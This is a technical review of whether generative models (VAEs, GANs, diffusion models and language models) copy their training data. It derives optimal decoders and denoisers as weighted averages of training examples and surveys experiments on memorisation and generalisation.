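# Do generative models copy their training data? Memorisation, generalisation and the nearest-neighbour interpretation

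## Generative models, memorisation and generalisation

A generative model is a machine-learning model that trains on existing examples of data, such as images, text, music or protein sequences, and produces new ones. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, describes it as an approximation of the process that produced the data, from which a user can draw new samples. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, compared popular and textbook definitions of the field and found two recurring requirements, that the output should resemble the training data and that it should not duplicate that data. Trained models do not always meet the second requirement. Image models have returned near-exact copies of training pictures, and language models have returned passages of training text word for word, but the same models also produce pictures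 and sentences that appear nowhere in their training data.

### Four families of model

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks. The encoder maps an example to a narrow probability distribution over short vectors called latent codes, and the decoder maps a latent code back to an example. Training teaches the two networks to reconstruct each training example from its code, while a penalty keeps the encoder's distributions close to a standard Gaussian. The reconstruction term and the penalty together form a lower bound on the log-probability of the data. To generate a new example, one draws a latent code from the standard Gaussian and runs the decoder on it.

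A generative adversarial network (GAN) also starts from a random vector, which a network called the generator turns into a sample. A second network, the discriminator, receives real and generated examples and outputs the probability that each one is real. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to tell real from generated examples more accurately and updating the generator to make the discriminator err more often. After training, the generator produces each sample in a single pass, without the discriminator. A GAN does not define an explicit probability for a given image, so we cannot directly compute the probability it assigns to a photograph from outside its training data.

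Diffusion models work by removing noise. During training, a network called the denoiser learns to estimate clean training examples from copies with Gaussian noise of varying strength added. The loss is the squared error of the estimate. In many implementations the network estimates the noise instead, which is equivalent because subtracting the noise leaves the clean example. Sampling starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly, often hundreds of times, removing a little noise at each step until an image remains.

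An autoregressive language model treats a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a whole text equals the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. To generate text, the model samples one token from these probabilities, appends it, and repeats.

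As Tewari points out, the families differ in where they use randomness. A VAE or a GAN uses it mainly at the start, in the random vector. A language model computes its probabilities deterministically and then samples each token at random, while a diffusion model starts from random noise and often adds more along the way. This matters for tracing an output to its sources. For instance, once the latent code is fixed, a VAE's decoder is an ordinary function from a vector to an image, and one can directly measure how close its output is to particular training examples.

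### Training data, capacity and memorisation

The training set is the collection of examples that a model learns from. Developers usually keep back a held-out set from the same source, which they use only for testing. Both sets come from the underlying distribution, the unknown process that produced the data and could produce more of it. The empirical distribution assigns probability 1/N to each of the N training examples and zero to everything else. Training uses the empirical distribution, but its purpose is to approximate the underlying one, and Pham attributes the whole question of memorisation and generalisation to the difference between the two. A model with no limit on what it could represent would fit the empirical distribution perfectly and so reproduce the training set.

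Real models have limited capacity, meaning that they can represent only a limited range of functions. Capacity is hard to measure for a neural network, so *Can VAEs Generate Novel Examples?* (Bozkurt, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2018) uses the number of parameters and layers as simple proxies.

Memorisation means storing particular training examples so that the model can reproduce them exactly or nearly. The law review article *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the fullest definition. By this definition, a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish memorisation from regurgitation, in which a model outputs such a copy, and from extraction, in which a user deliberately causes it to. In their account, memorisation happens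 during training and is a property of the trained model, whether or not anyone prompts the model to output the copy. Finding no copies in a batch of samples is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised nothing.

### Three idealised generators

The crudest generator of faces stores all its training photographs and returns one on request. Given a query, such as a latent code or a noisy picture, it can return the stored face closest to the query under some chosen distance, which is nearest-neighbour matching. Some working systems are deliberately similar to this. *Exemplar VAE* (2020) describes an autoencoder that generates by transforming stored examples, which may number in the thousands. After training, users can replace the stored set with a different and larger one.

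Another generator returns a weighted average of the stored faces, giving more weight to those closer to the query. If one face has nearly all the weight, the result is essentially that face, and the generator acts as a lookup. If twenty faces share the weight, the result matches none of them and, when the averaging is done pixel by pixel, will probably be blurry. *Scaling Non-Parametric Sampling with Representation* (2025) instead presents a generator that assembles a picture from coherent parts of several training images. Such a picture can be sharp and new as a whole even though every part of it comes from the training set.

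An ideal generator has learned the underlying distribution. If trained on photographs of faces, it produces faces of people who do not exist, with each kind of face as common as it is in the world. Its samples will occasionally resemble a training photograph, about as often as new photographs of strangers would. Resemblance alone therefore does not prove copying; it has to be compared with the resemblance expected by chance.

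Trained networks need not match any of these exactly, and a single network may behave like different ones on different queries.

### Four meanings of generalisation

Generalisation broadly means capturing the distribution behind the training examples, but researchers agree on little beyond that. Bozkurt and colleagues complained in 2018 that work on generative models had neither a clear definition of generalisation nor an accepted way to measure it, and researchers still use the word in at least four different senses.

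One sign of generalisation is a high average log-probability on held-out data, meaning examples the model never trained on. A higher average means the model fits such data better. This test suits language models, which compute exact probabilities. VAEs and diffusion models usually provide only a bound on the probability, and GANs provide neither.

The samples should also be new, and collectively they should fit the underlying distribution. Realism is fairly easy to judge by eye, but variety and novelty are much harder.

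Some researchers also expect a model that generalises to handle combinations or classes absent from training. Bozkurt and colleagues give the example of a dataset that contains every shape and every colour but not every pairing of them. A model that generalises in their sense should handle the missing pairs. *Tensor Network Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* (2024) instead limits generalisation to the similarity between the learned distribution and the one that supplied the examples. It treats sampling from a distribution with no examples as a separate task, which might trade off against generalisation. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it matters because a model can fail on a withheld class and still have learned the distribution that supplied its training examples.

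The most recent of the four is agreement between models trained on different data. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of denoisers on non-overlapping sets of face photographs and started both from the same noise. With about 100,000 photographs each, the two models produced nearly identical faces that resembled nothing in either training set. Since the models shared no training photographs, neither could have produced that face by copying. The paper defines generalisation narrowly, as near-zero variance between models, and deliberately leaves aside bias, meaning how far the models' shared answer is from the truth.

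*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows that a model can pass one of these tests and fail another. A lookup table with enough stored photographs produces convincing images, because they are real photographs, but it scores very badly on held-out data because it assigns almost no probability to a photograph outside the table.

In their reverse case, a generator that copies its training data almost all the time would score about as well on held-out images as a good model. The generator is a mixture that samples from a good model p 1% of the time and from a lookup table q otherwise, so 99% of its samples are copies. It gives any held-out image x a probability of at least 0.01·p(x), so the log-probability is at most log 100 lower than under p, which is about 4.61 nats (the unit of log-probability under natural logarithms). Log-probabilities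 for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels can differ by thousands of nats between models, so a penalty of 4.61 would be hard to notice.

Agreement is also a flawed test, because models trained on separate data can agree without having learned much from it. A program that always draws the same grey square would agree perfectly across any two datasets. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) studied a linear model that uses only the mean and covariance of its training images, that is, the average image and how pixels vary together. Two versions of this model, fitted to separate halves of a face dataset, agreed even more closely than deep networks did, although the model cannot represent any structure beyond those two statistics. Much of the agreement between deep networks may therefore come from simple statistics that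 any two large samples of faces share.

In *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, Maillard and Goldt (2026) quantify this gap exactly for linear models of Gaussian data. Their data vary equally in every direction except one, which has extra variance β and represents the main hidden factor. As the number of examples per dimension grows, two separately trained models agree more and more, and the special direction has almost no influence on that agreement. The models begin to recover this direction only when the number of examples per dimension exceeds 1/β². When β is 0.5, this threshold is four examples per dimension, by which point the models' outputs already agree closely. Maillard and Goldt also note that, outside the Gaussian case, two models can match simply because both omit the same part of the data. For example, two face generators could agree on everything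 else while both failing to draw anyone in glasses.

### Copying in one region and generalising in another

So far we have judged the model as a whole, but memorisation can be local. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, explain this using two classical ways of estimating a distribution. Fitting a single Gaussian uses all the data, so removing one example barely changes the result unless that example is an outlier. A kernel density estimate instead places a small bump of probability on every training example and adds the bumps up. Where examples are close together, the bumps overlap and no single one matters much. In a sparse region, one bump may stand alone, and any sample from there will look like the training example beneath it.

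van den Burg and Williams argue that deep generative models face the same problem wherever the data give weak support, and they detect it by leaving examples out of training. They separate it from overfitting, a global fault in which performance on the training set pulls away from performance on held-out data. A model can therefore show a healthy held-out average and still hold near copies of some unusual examples. The converse holds too: one copied photograph does not establish that the model produces everything else by copying.

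### The nearest-neighbour question

Bozkurt and colleagues hypothesise that a VAE decoder with enough capacity performs nearest-neighbour matching, with closeness measured between latent codes. This is the strong version of the suspicion that generative models copy their training data. For other families of generative models too, one can ask whether a high-capacity generator works by finding the closest training example and returning it, and how one would tell.

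To tell a lookup from a learned rule, we need a query on which the two would give visibly different answers. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took this approach with simple pictures in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*. They trained a diffusion model to draw circles of a requested size, using only the sixteen whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels, and counted a drawing as correct if its overlap with the true circle (shared area divided by combined area) reached 90 per cent. The model scored 96.8 per cent on sizes between the trained ones. For much of the range, this is weak evidence of understanding, because a lookup would pass as well. A stored circle of radius 12, for example, overlaps a circle of radius 12.5 by 92 per cent.

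Sizes outside the training range are more informative. For radius 24, a lookup would return its largest circle, of radius 20, which overlaps the correct one by only 69 per cent. The model succeeded at radius 24 in every training run. It failed in every run from radius 27 upwards, and scored 51.5 per cent over all the out-of-range sizes. Even when it failed, it came closer to the requested size than the nearest trained size would have, except at radius 1. Neither a lookup nor a general rule for drawing circles fits these results.

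The answer can also depend on the network. In a companion experiment, Sethi and colleagues trained models to draw arrows at angles from 45 to 315 degrees, then tested them on the missing angles. Four of ten runs of a transformer, the type of network also used in the circle experiment, drew the arrow accurately at every missing angle. A U-Net, a convolutional network common in diffusion models, scored 11.2 per cent with the same training data and about the same number of parameters. Returning the nearest trained angle would give exactly the same score. This match does not prove that the U-Net worked that way, but the experiment shows that the training set and parameter count alone do not determine whether a generator will behave like a lookup.

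## Why a model with unlimited capacity reproduces its training set

The hypothesis that a high-capacity VAE decoder returns the nearest training example is based on a theorem from *Amortized Inference Regularization* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2018). The theorem shows that if a decoder could represent any function and training found the best one, it would output a weighted average of the training examples. Diffusion models have an almost identical optimum, and GANs and language models have close counterparts.

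### The best decoder for a fixed encoder

Suppose the encoder is fixed and only the decoder can change. The penalty in the VAE's training objective is then a constant, and the best decoder is the one that maximises the reconstruction term:

(1/N) Σᵢ E[log p(xᵢ | g(z))], with z drawn from q(z|xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of the N training examples, z is a latent code, and q(z|xᵢ) is the encoder's density for z given the input xᵢ. The decoder's output for z is g(z), and E is the average over codes.

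Shu and colleagues use "unlimited capacity" to mean that g can be any function from codes to outputs. The best output can therefore be chosen for each code separately, with no compromise between neighbouring codes. A real network has to compromise because it uses the same parameters for every code.

Now take a single code z. Several training examples could have produced it, since the encoder maps each example to a spread of codes. Bayes' rule gives the probability that z came from xᵢ. Every example starts with the same probability, 1/N, which cancels:

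wᵢ(z) = q(z|xᵢ) / Σⱼ q(z|xⱼ)

The decoder has to give one output for all these candidates. If it treats errors as Gaussian with a fixed variance, maximising the log-probability means minimising the weighted squared error Σᵢ wᵢ(z)‖xᵢ − g‖². The derivative with respect to g is 2Σᵢ wᵢ(z)(g − xᵢ). The weights sum to one, so the derivative is zero when

g*(z) = Σᵢ wᵢ(z) xᵢ

Shu and colleagues prove this for a wider class of decoders, the exponential family, where the average may be of a fixed function of each example instead of the example itself. For black-and-white pixels, that function is the pixel value, so the optimal output is a weighted average of training images, as Bozkurt and colleagues point out.

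Whether this average amounts to a lookup depends on the encoder. Suppose each code is a single number, and the encoder maps one face to a Gaussian centred on 0 and another to a Gaussian centred on 1. If both Gaussians have a standard deviation of 1, the code 0.4 gives the two faces weights of about 0.52 and 0.48, and the output looks like a double exposure. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the first face gets 99.995% of the weight. With narrow, well-separated Gaussians, the optimal decoder therefore performs nearest-neighbour matching between latent codes. (If the widths differ, the "nearest" example is the one with the highest density at z, which may not have the closest centre.) The reconstruction term favours narrow Gaussians, because overlap forces the decoder to blend examples, but the penalty on the encoder counteracts this narrowing.

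Shu and colleagues reasoned that a smoother encoder would spread the weights over more examples and so reduce overfitting in the decoder. They tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using the same decoder architecture throughout. An ordinary VAE had a negative log-likelihood of 86.93 nats on held-out digits (lower is better). Adding noise to the encoder's input for part of the training objective improved this to 86.46, while a much larger encoder worsened it to 87.43. The differences are small, but they suggest that the encoder affects how well the decoder generalises.

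### The best denoiser for a finite training set

For diffusion models the weights do not depend on a learned encoder. Let the noise level σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise that training adds to every coordinate of an example. A given noisy point x could have come from any training example, although distant ones are less likely. Bayes' rule again gives the probabilities:

wᵢ(x, σ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/2σ²)

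This formula is a softmax, a function that exponentiates a list of scores and divides each result by the total. The score of each example is minus its squared distance from x, divided by twice the noise variance. As before, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the weighted average:

m(x, σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x, σ) xᵢ

*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (Dodson, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls this function the empirical optimal denoiser. Anyone who has the training set can compute it without a neural network.

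To generate a sample with it, one starts from strong noise and lowers σ gradually, moving x according to the equation

dx/dσ = (x − m(x, σ))/σ

As σ falls, x moves towards the current estimate m. When σ is small, dividing by 2σ² magnifies slight differences in squared distance, so the nearest example, xₖ, gets almost all the weight and m is practically equal to xₖ. The equation becomes dx/dσ = (x − xₖ)/σ, and its solution is x − xₖ = cσ for some constant vector c. Halving the noise halves the distance to xₖ, and at zero noise the sample is exactly xₖ. The only exceptions are paths that stay perfectly balanced between examples, and a random start has zero probability of being on one.

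If the initial noise is strong enough, the sampler is equally likely to end at each of the N training examples, so it reproduces the empirical distribution. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) describes the end of this process as nearest-neighbour retrieval. *Diffusion and Flow Matching* (Bertrand and Massias, 2026) derives the same result for flow matching, a closely related method in which the network learns the velocity that carries noise to data. The best velocity is also a softmax-weighted sum over training examples, and following it leads only to training examples.

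### GANs and language models

In a GAN, a discriminator of unlimited capacity could detect any difference between the generated samples and the training set. The generator could then avoid detection only by matching the training set's empirical distribution. Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization and Memorization*, expect a GAN trained for long enough to converge to this distribution. They prove a version of this for a simpler model, which learns to reweight a fixed starting distribution. During training, that model first comes close to the underlying distribution, and later either converges to the training examples or diverges.

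The optimum for an autoregressive language model is a table of next-token frequencies. Suppose a context c occurs N(c) times in the training text, and the token k follows it N(c, k) times. For that context, training maximises Σₖ N(c, k) log pₖ subject to Σₖ pₖ = 1. The solution is the observed frequency, pₖ = N(c, k)/N(c), as *LLM Biases* (2026) proves in a lemma. If "once upon a" comes before "time" 98 times and before "midnight" twice, the optimal probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) rewrites the training loss as a sum over distinct contexts, each with its own next-token frequencies. A model with unlimited capacity can fit the frequencies for each context separately.

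A standard language model can only approach this optimum, because its output layer gives every token some probability even though most tokens never follow a given context in the training text. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) shows that the loss therefore stays above its lower bound for any finite parameters, but can come arbitrarily close to it under certain conditions.

If the context always includes everything since the start of the document, multiplying these frequencies gives the share of training documents identical to the generated one. Sampling then returns whole documents from the training set, in proportion to how often they occur there. With a short context, the model could splice documents together at phrases they share. In either case, a context that occurs only once in the training set has only one continuation there, which the optimal model repeats word for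 word.

Adding Gaussian noise to a training example can produce any possible input, so the diffusion loss determines the best output for every noisy input. The language-model loss, however, determines the best output only for contexts that occur in the training data, and most prompts that people write do not occur there.

### Counting the examples behind an output

Between a pure lookup and an average over the whole training set, it helps to have a number for how many examples contribute. Weight perplexity is the exponential of the entropy of the weights:

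perplexity = exp(−Σᵢ wᵢ log wᵢ)

The perplexity is k if k examples share the weight equally, and 1 if one example has all the weight. Bozkurt and colleagues measured it in trained VAEs and found that it was close to 1 for most test digits.

For a training set of 0, 1 and 3 and a noisy observation of 0.8, the squared distances are 0.64, 0.04 and 4.84. At noise level 1, we halve each distance, negate it and exponentiate, which gives about 0.726, 0.980 and 0.089. Dividing by their total, 1.795, gives weights of about 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05. The output is the weighted average of the training numbers, about 0.69 with unrounded weights, and the perplexity of the weights is about 2.3. The table shows the same calculation at other noise levels.

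| Noise level σ | Weight on 0 | Weight on 1 | Weight on 3 | Output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 1.32 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.77 | under 0.001 | 0.77 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

With strong noise, the observation carries almost no information, so the best guess is close to the mean of the training set. With weak noise, the best guess is the nearest training example.

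For diffusion models, this perplexity describes a single denoising step. At noise level 1, the output of 0.69 matches none of the three numbers, but a sampler that starts from 0.8 at that level and follows the equation down to zero noise still ends at 1. So a high perplexity early in sampling is not evidence that the final output is new. The perplexity is also calculated from the formula for the optimum, so it describes a trained network only if the network's outputs are close to that optimum.

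### Why one example dominates in high dimension

With images, one training example dominates even when the noise looks overwhelming, whereas with three numbers on a line, the noise has to be quite weak before this happens.

To see why, take a noisy copy of the training image x₁, with d coordinates and noise of standard deviation σ. Its squared distance from x₁ is about σ²d. Its squared distance from another training image xⱼ is about σ²d + ‖x₁ − xⱼ‖², because in high dimension random noise is nearly perpendicular to the line between any two given images. The noise adds the same amount to both distances, so it cancels when we compare the weights:

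wⱼ/w₁ ≈ exp(−‖x₁ − xⱼ‖²/2σ²)

The squared distance between two images is a sum over all their coordinates, so it tends to grow in proportion to d. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. Suppose two such images differ by an average squared amount of 0.1 per coordinate, and the noise level is 1. The noise in each coordinate is about three times as large as the typical difference between the images, so it is impossible to tell from a single pixel which image is underneath, but it is possible from all 3,072 coordinates together. The exponent is about −154, so the wrong image gets roughly 10⁻⁶⁷ times the weight of the right one, and even a billion such images would barely affect the average.

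This is why adding data helps so slowly. Each new example adds one term to the total weight on the other examples, but each term shrinks exponentially with the dimension d. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that the distance between the actual weights and a perfect lookup is at most proportional to the number of other examples times a factor that falls exponentially with d.

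Dodson and colleagues calculated where this happens for 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs. On average over 20 of the images, their theorem guarantees with 95% probability that the original has more than 95% of the weight when the noise level is below 2.25. It guarantees a weight below 60% only when the noise level is above 22.54. Their sampler starts at a noise level of 80 and stops at 0.002, so the exact optimum acts as a lookup for much of the sampling process.

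### The collapse onto a single example

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, used methods from statistical physics to work out when a sampler with the exact optimum becomes bound for one training example. They found three stages. At first the sample is close to pure noise and could still become anything. A transition called speciation then determines its broad class, such as pandas rather than seashores, but does not yet tie it to a particular training image. After a second transition, called collapse, the sample is bound for one training example.

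They locate the collapse by comparing volumes. At noise level σ, the noisy copies of one training example fill a ball whose volume is proportional to σᵈ, so N separate balls have a total volume proportional to Nσᵈ. The noisy copies of everything that the underlying distribution could produce fill a larger region. If the data form a Gaussian cluster with variance v in every coordinate, the volume of that region is proportional to (v + σ²)^(d/2), with the same constant. While the noise is strong, the balls overlap and cover the region, and the training set is a good substitute for the underlying distribution. As the noise falls, the balls shrink and gaps open between them. The collapse occurs when the two volumes are equal. In the noise scale used here, this is at

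σ² = v / (N^(2/d) − 1)

With 50,000 training examples in two dimensions, the collapse happens when the noise has fallen below half a per cent of the data's standard deviation, an amount that would hardly be visible in the output. With the same number of examples in 3,072 dimensions, it happens when the noise is still about twelve times the data's standard deviation. Delaying it until the noise equals the data's standard deviation would take 2^(d/2) examples, where d is the number of dimensions, or about 10⁴⁶² examples for d = 3,072.

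These figures exaggerate the problem for photographs, which vary in far fewer independent ways than their number of pixels suggests. Biroli and colleagues therefore also tested their prediction on real images, training networks on 2,000 images from ImageNet or 200 from LSUN, two large photograph collections. They stopped the sampler partway, made two copies of the unfinished sample, and continued each with different random noise. If both copies ended on the same training image, the outcome was already determined when they made the copies. The collapse times they measured agreed well with the prediction. They had to keep the training sets this small because networks trained on more images could not represent the sharp changes in the optimum at low noise.

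*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, reports that speciation and collapse also occur in diffusion models of discrete data.

### Why overfitting is not harmless here

In supervised learning, where a model learns to predict labels, large networks can match every training label, including the wrong ones, and often still predict well on new data. Researchers call this benign overfitting. In a related pattern, double descent, the error on new data rises as the model approaches the size needed to fit every label, then falls again as the model grows further. Diffusion training is also a regression problem with a squared error, so one might expect the same behaviour.

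Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues describe how benign overfitting works in a well-understood class of wide networks. The fitted function has a smooth part, which fits the real pattern, and narrow spikes at the training points, which fit the errors in the labels. New inputs almost never land on a spike, so the spikes don't make predictions worse.

For a diffusion model, however, the function that minimises the training loss is the wrong one. It is the empirical optimal denoiser, whereas a good generator needs the optimal denoiser for the underlying distribution. Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, show that no function can be close to both when the two are far apart. For any numbers s, a and b, (s − a)² + (s − b)² is at least (a − b)²/2. Their first lemma extends this inequality to functions. At each noise level, the average error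 on the training set and the average error on the underlying distribution add up to at least half the expected squared gap between the two denoisers.

The two targets are close only if the noisy training set resembles the noisy underlying distribution. Farghly and colleagues prove that, at low noise, the number of examples this requires grows exponentially with the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the data vary. The result holds for any architecture, but its constants are loose. Their bound on the number of examples is (8√d·σ)^(−d′/2), where d is the number of coordinates, d′ is the intrinsic dimension and σ is a noise level that depends on the training error. The bound is informative only when 8√d·σ is below 1. For images with 3,072 coordinates, that means a noise level below about 0.002, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the requirement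 grows than for estimating how many photographs a developer needs.

In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained U-Nets with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters on small greyscale photographs of faces, pairing each photograph with a fixed number m of noise patterns. As the networks grew, the test error showed double descent, but the second descent levelled off above the earlier minimum. In a simplified network that they analysed mathematically, the error peaked when the number of parameters was comparable to m times the number of training examples. In ordinary training, m is roughly the number of passes over the data, often in the thousands, so the peak lies at very large model sizes. Overfitting begins at much smaller sizes, when the number of parameters is comparable to the number of examples.

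According to Urfin and colleagues, the mechanism behind benign overfitting still operates, but it leads training to the wrong function. Among all the functions that fit the training pairs, training tends to find one that also works well when fresh noise is added to the same photographs. The function that does this best is the empirical optimal denoiser, which reproduces the training photographs.

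This also explains an apparent conflict with Farghly and colleagues, who found a single U-shaped error curve and no second descent. Their analysis averages over all possible noise, which corresponds to an infinite m, and in that limit the peak disappears. In both papers, fitting the training loss too closely is harmful. Large networks can still be a good choice, because in the experiments of Urfin and colleagues, those that stopped training early did better than fully trained networks of any size.

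### An optimum that training need not reach

All these derivations describe the minimum of a training loss. They do not show that training reaches this minimum, or that a network with nearly the same loss behaves the same way. Developers train with limited time and capacity, usually using architectures that cannot easily represent the minimum. Some restrictions also change the minimum. For instance, a denoiser that uses only a small patch around each pixel can at best match patches, and it may combine patches from different training images.

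Randomness in the loss is probably not what makes trained models depart from the optimum and generalise. Each training step compares the network's output with one example instead of the exact weighted average, and one proposal is that this noise might keep the network from fitting the average precisely. Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* by training flow-matching models directly on the exact average. The models performed about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better. This is partly because one example dominates the average in high dimension, and when that example has nearly all the weight, it is almost the same target as the average.

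Training time is a stronger candidate. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) argues that the time a diffusion model takes to start memorising grows in proportion to the size of its training set. With a large training set, developers stop training long before that point. Marion and Wu consider this enough to explain why large models rarely copy, and think it is harder to explain what the models learn before they start to memorise.

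Even a model that copies can be far from the optimum. Dodson and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that 92.2% of its samples were copies. They counted a sample as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. They then gave the network held-out images with noise added and applied the same test to its one-step estimates. Below a noise level of 0.3, the exact optimum returned a near copy of a training image almost every time. The trained network did so at most about 26% of the time, at intermediate noise levels, and almost never at very low noise.

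Copying depended mainly on the network used at intermediate noise levels. When Dodson and colleagues replaced the network at those levels with one trained on 50,000 images, which itself produced no copies, the share of copies fell from 92.2% to zero. Replacing it only at high noise or only at low noise made almost no difference. By the time the noise is low, the sample is already close to one training image, so a denoiser that only removes the remaining noise will complete the copy.

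A very low training loss does not guarantee copying either. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues analysed wide networks in a regime where they behave like a simpler kernel method, with about as many training examples as dimensions. These networks can reach almost zero training loss by fitting narrow bumps around the training examples. The sampler never encounters these bumps, so the networks do not reproduce the training set. They also fail to generalise, because away from the bumps they lose the correlations in the data and treat their input as pure noise.

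## Autoencoders tested on digits and shapes they never saw

At the theoretical optimum, a VAE's decoder returns a weighted average of training images, often dominated by a single image. Bozkurt and colleagues tested whether trained VAEs behave this way by having them reconstruct images of a digit left out of training. A decoder that can only return or blend training images should fail to draw a nine if it was trained only on the digits 0 to 8.

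### Reconstructing an unseen nine

Bozkurt and colleagues compared two architectures on MNIST, both with latent codes of 50 numbers. The shallow one had one hidden layer of 400 neurons in the encoder and one in the decoder. The deep one had three in each, with 400, 200 and 100 neurons. They trained each architecture twice, once on all ten digits and once without the nines. They passed test digits through all four models and compared each output with the input and with the weighted average that an unlimited decoder would return for the same code.

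When the training set included all ten digits, the outputs of both architectures looked much like the weighted averages. This is weak evidence of a lookup, because MNIST has 60,000 training digits. Most test digits closely match at least one of them, so a faithful reconstruction would look like that match anyway.

When trained without nines, the deep model turned nines into something like the stored digits, while the shallow model drew passable nines. To test this on more than a few pictures, Bozkurt and colleagues used binary cross-entropy to measure the pixel-by-pixel mismatch between images. For most test nines, the shallow model's output was closer to the input than to the weighted average, and the deep model's output was closer to the weighted average.

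The deep model's layers also became narrower, which alone could have caused the failure. However, Bozkurt, Brooks and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in a larger follow-up, *Rate-Regularization and Generalization in VAEs*, with 400 neurons in each of the three hidden layers, and got the same result.

The 2018 experiment also included 17 architectures of different depths and sizes. VAEs with one hidden layer reproduced the unseen digit regardless of their number of parameters, while VAEs with three hidden layers produced outputs that looked more like the weighted average. Depth therefore seems to matter more than parameter count. The comparison was made by eye, on one input image for each withheld digit, so it supports a trend but not a precise threshold.

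All these tests gave the decoder a code computed from a real nine. The shallow model's success shows that some codes produce nines, but not that a code drawn at random from the standard Gaussian would. The experiment therefore tests whether the decoder can draw something new, which is a weaker requirement than generating it from a random code.

### What a weight perplexity of 1 measures

In all four models, the weight perplexities had a high peak at 1, so for most test digits one training example had nearly all the weight. This was true even of the shallow model that drew nines without any in its training data, though its drawings were clearly not copies of a stored digit.

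The weights depend only on the encoder, so a perplexity of 1 describes what an unlimited decoder would return, not what the trained one returns. Bozkurt and colleagues treat perplexity as a characteristic of the encoder because it was similar in the shallow and deep models, even though the models' outputs differed.

A perplexity of 1 also doesn't mean that the code is close to any training example, because the weights always add up to one. Suppose the encoder's Gaussians all have the same width, and the code for an unseen nine is ten standard deviations from the nearest stored digit's code and eleven from the next. The nearest digit gets e^((121−100)/2), or about 36,000, times the weight of the next one, so the perplexity is practically 1 even though the code is far from both digits.

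Showing that a decoder copies therefore requires checking its outputs as well as the weights. Bozkurt and colleagues did this for a VAE with two-dimensional codes, whose latent space can be drawn as a flat map. They trained it on only 100 digits, ten of each kind, because they did not expect a decoder with such a small code to come close to the unlimited case on the full dataset. The encoder's Gaussians shrank almost to points. According to the 2021 paper, at each point in about 96% of the region shown, a single training digit has more than 99% of the weight, and the decoder's output closely matches that digit.

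This is the clearest case of nearest-neighbour matching in either paper, but it's also the easiest to produce, because there are only 100 images and the network is large enough to store them. The 96% is a share of the map's area, and the share of randomly generated samples that are copies could be higher or lower, since the standard Gaussian puts more samples near the centre.

### Separating the amount of data from its density

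With MNIST, researchers cannot control how far a test digit is from the training set, so for the follow-up Bozkurt and colleagues made their own dataset of 163,840 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels. Every image shows a J-shaped tetromino, a piece made of four squares as in the game Tetris. The pieces vary in rotation, colour, size, horizontal position and vertical position. The researchers chose the J because turning it changes many pixels, which makes it easy to detect when a model returns a stored neighbour instead of the right piece. This was harder to detect with the simpler shapes in an existing dataset.

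They trained more than 6,000 VAEs on this and other datasets, mostly fully connected networks with 512 neurons per hidden layer and codes of ten numbers. The tetromino experiments used four ways of choosing the training images.

| Split | Training images | How they were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random half | about 82,000 | At random from the full dataset |
| Constant volume | 8,000 and up | At random from the full dataset, so fewer images are also further apart |
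| Constant density | 8,000 and up | From a narrower range of sizes, colours and so on, so fewer images are just as close together |
| Checkerboard | about 82,000 | From alternating blocks of the full range |

With two factors, such as size and colour, a checkerboard split would divide the range of each into bands, forming a grid of alternating black and white squares. The model would train on the pieces in the black squares and be tested on those in the white ones. Every size and every colour occurs in training, but the combinations in the white squares do not. Each test piece has training pieces that are similar to it in one factor and differ only in the other. The actual split does the same with all five factors, so it tests new combinations without including sizes or colours outside the range covered in training.

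VAEs trained on a random half of the images showed no sign of memorisation, and deeper networks reconstructed unseen pieces better. When the networks were trained on 16,384 images spread over the full range, some of the three-layer networks' outputs resembled stored pieces, but the one-layer networks showed no such copying.

The typical pixel distance between a test image and its nearest training image predicted performance better than the size of the training set did. When Bozkurt and colleagues reduced the number of images but kept their density constant, the results for three-layer networks hardly changed, even with about 8,000 images. The checkerboard had five times as many training images as the sparse split, but the typical distance was the same for both, and networks performed about equally well on them.

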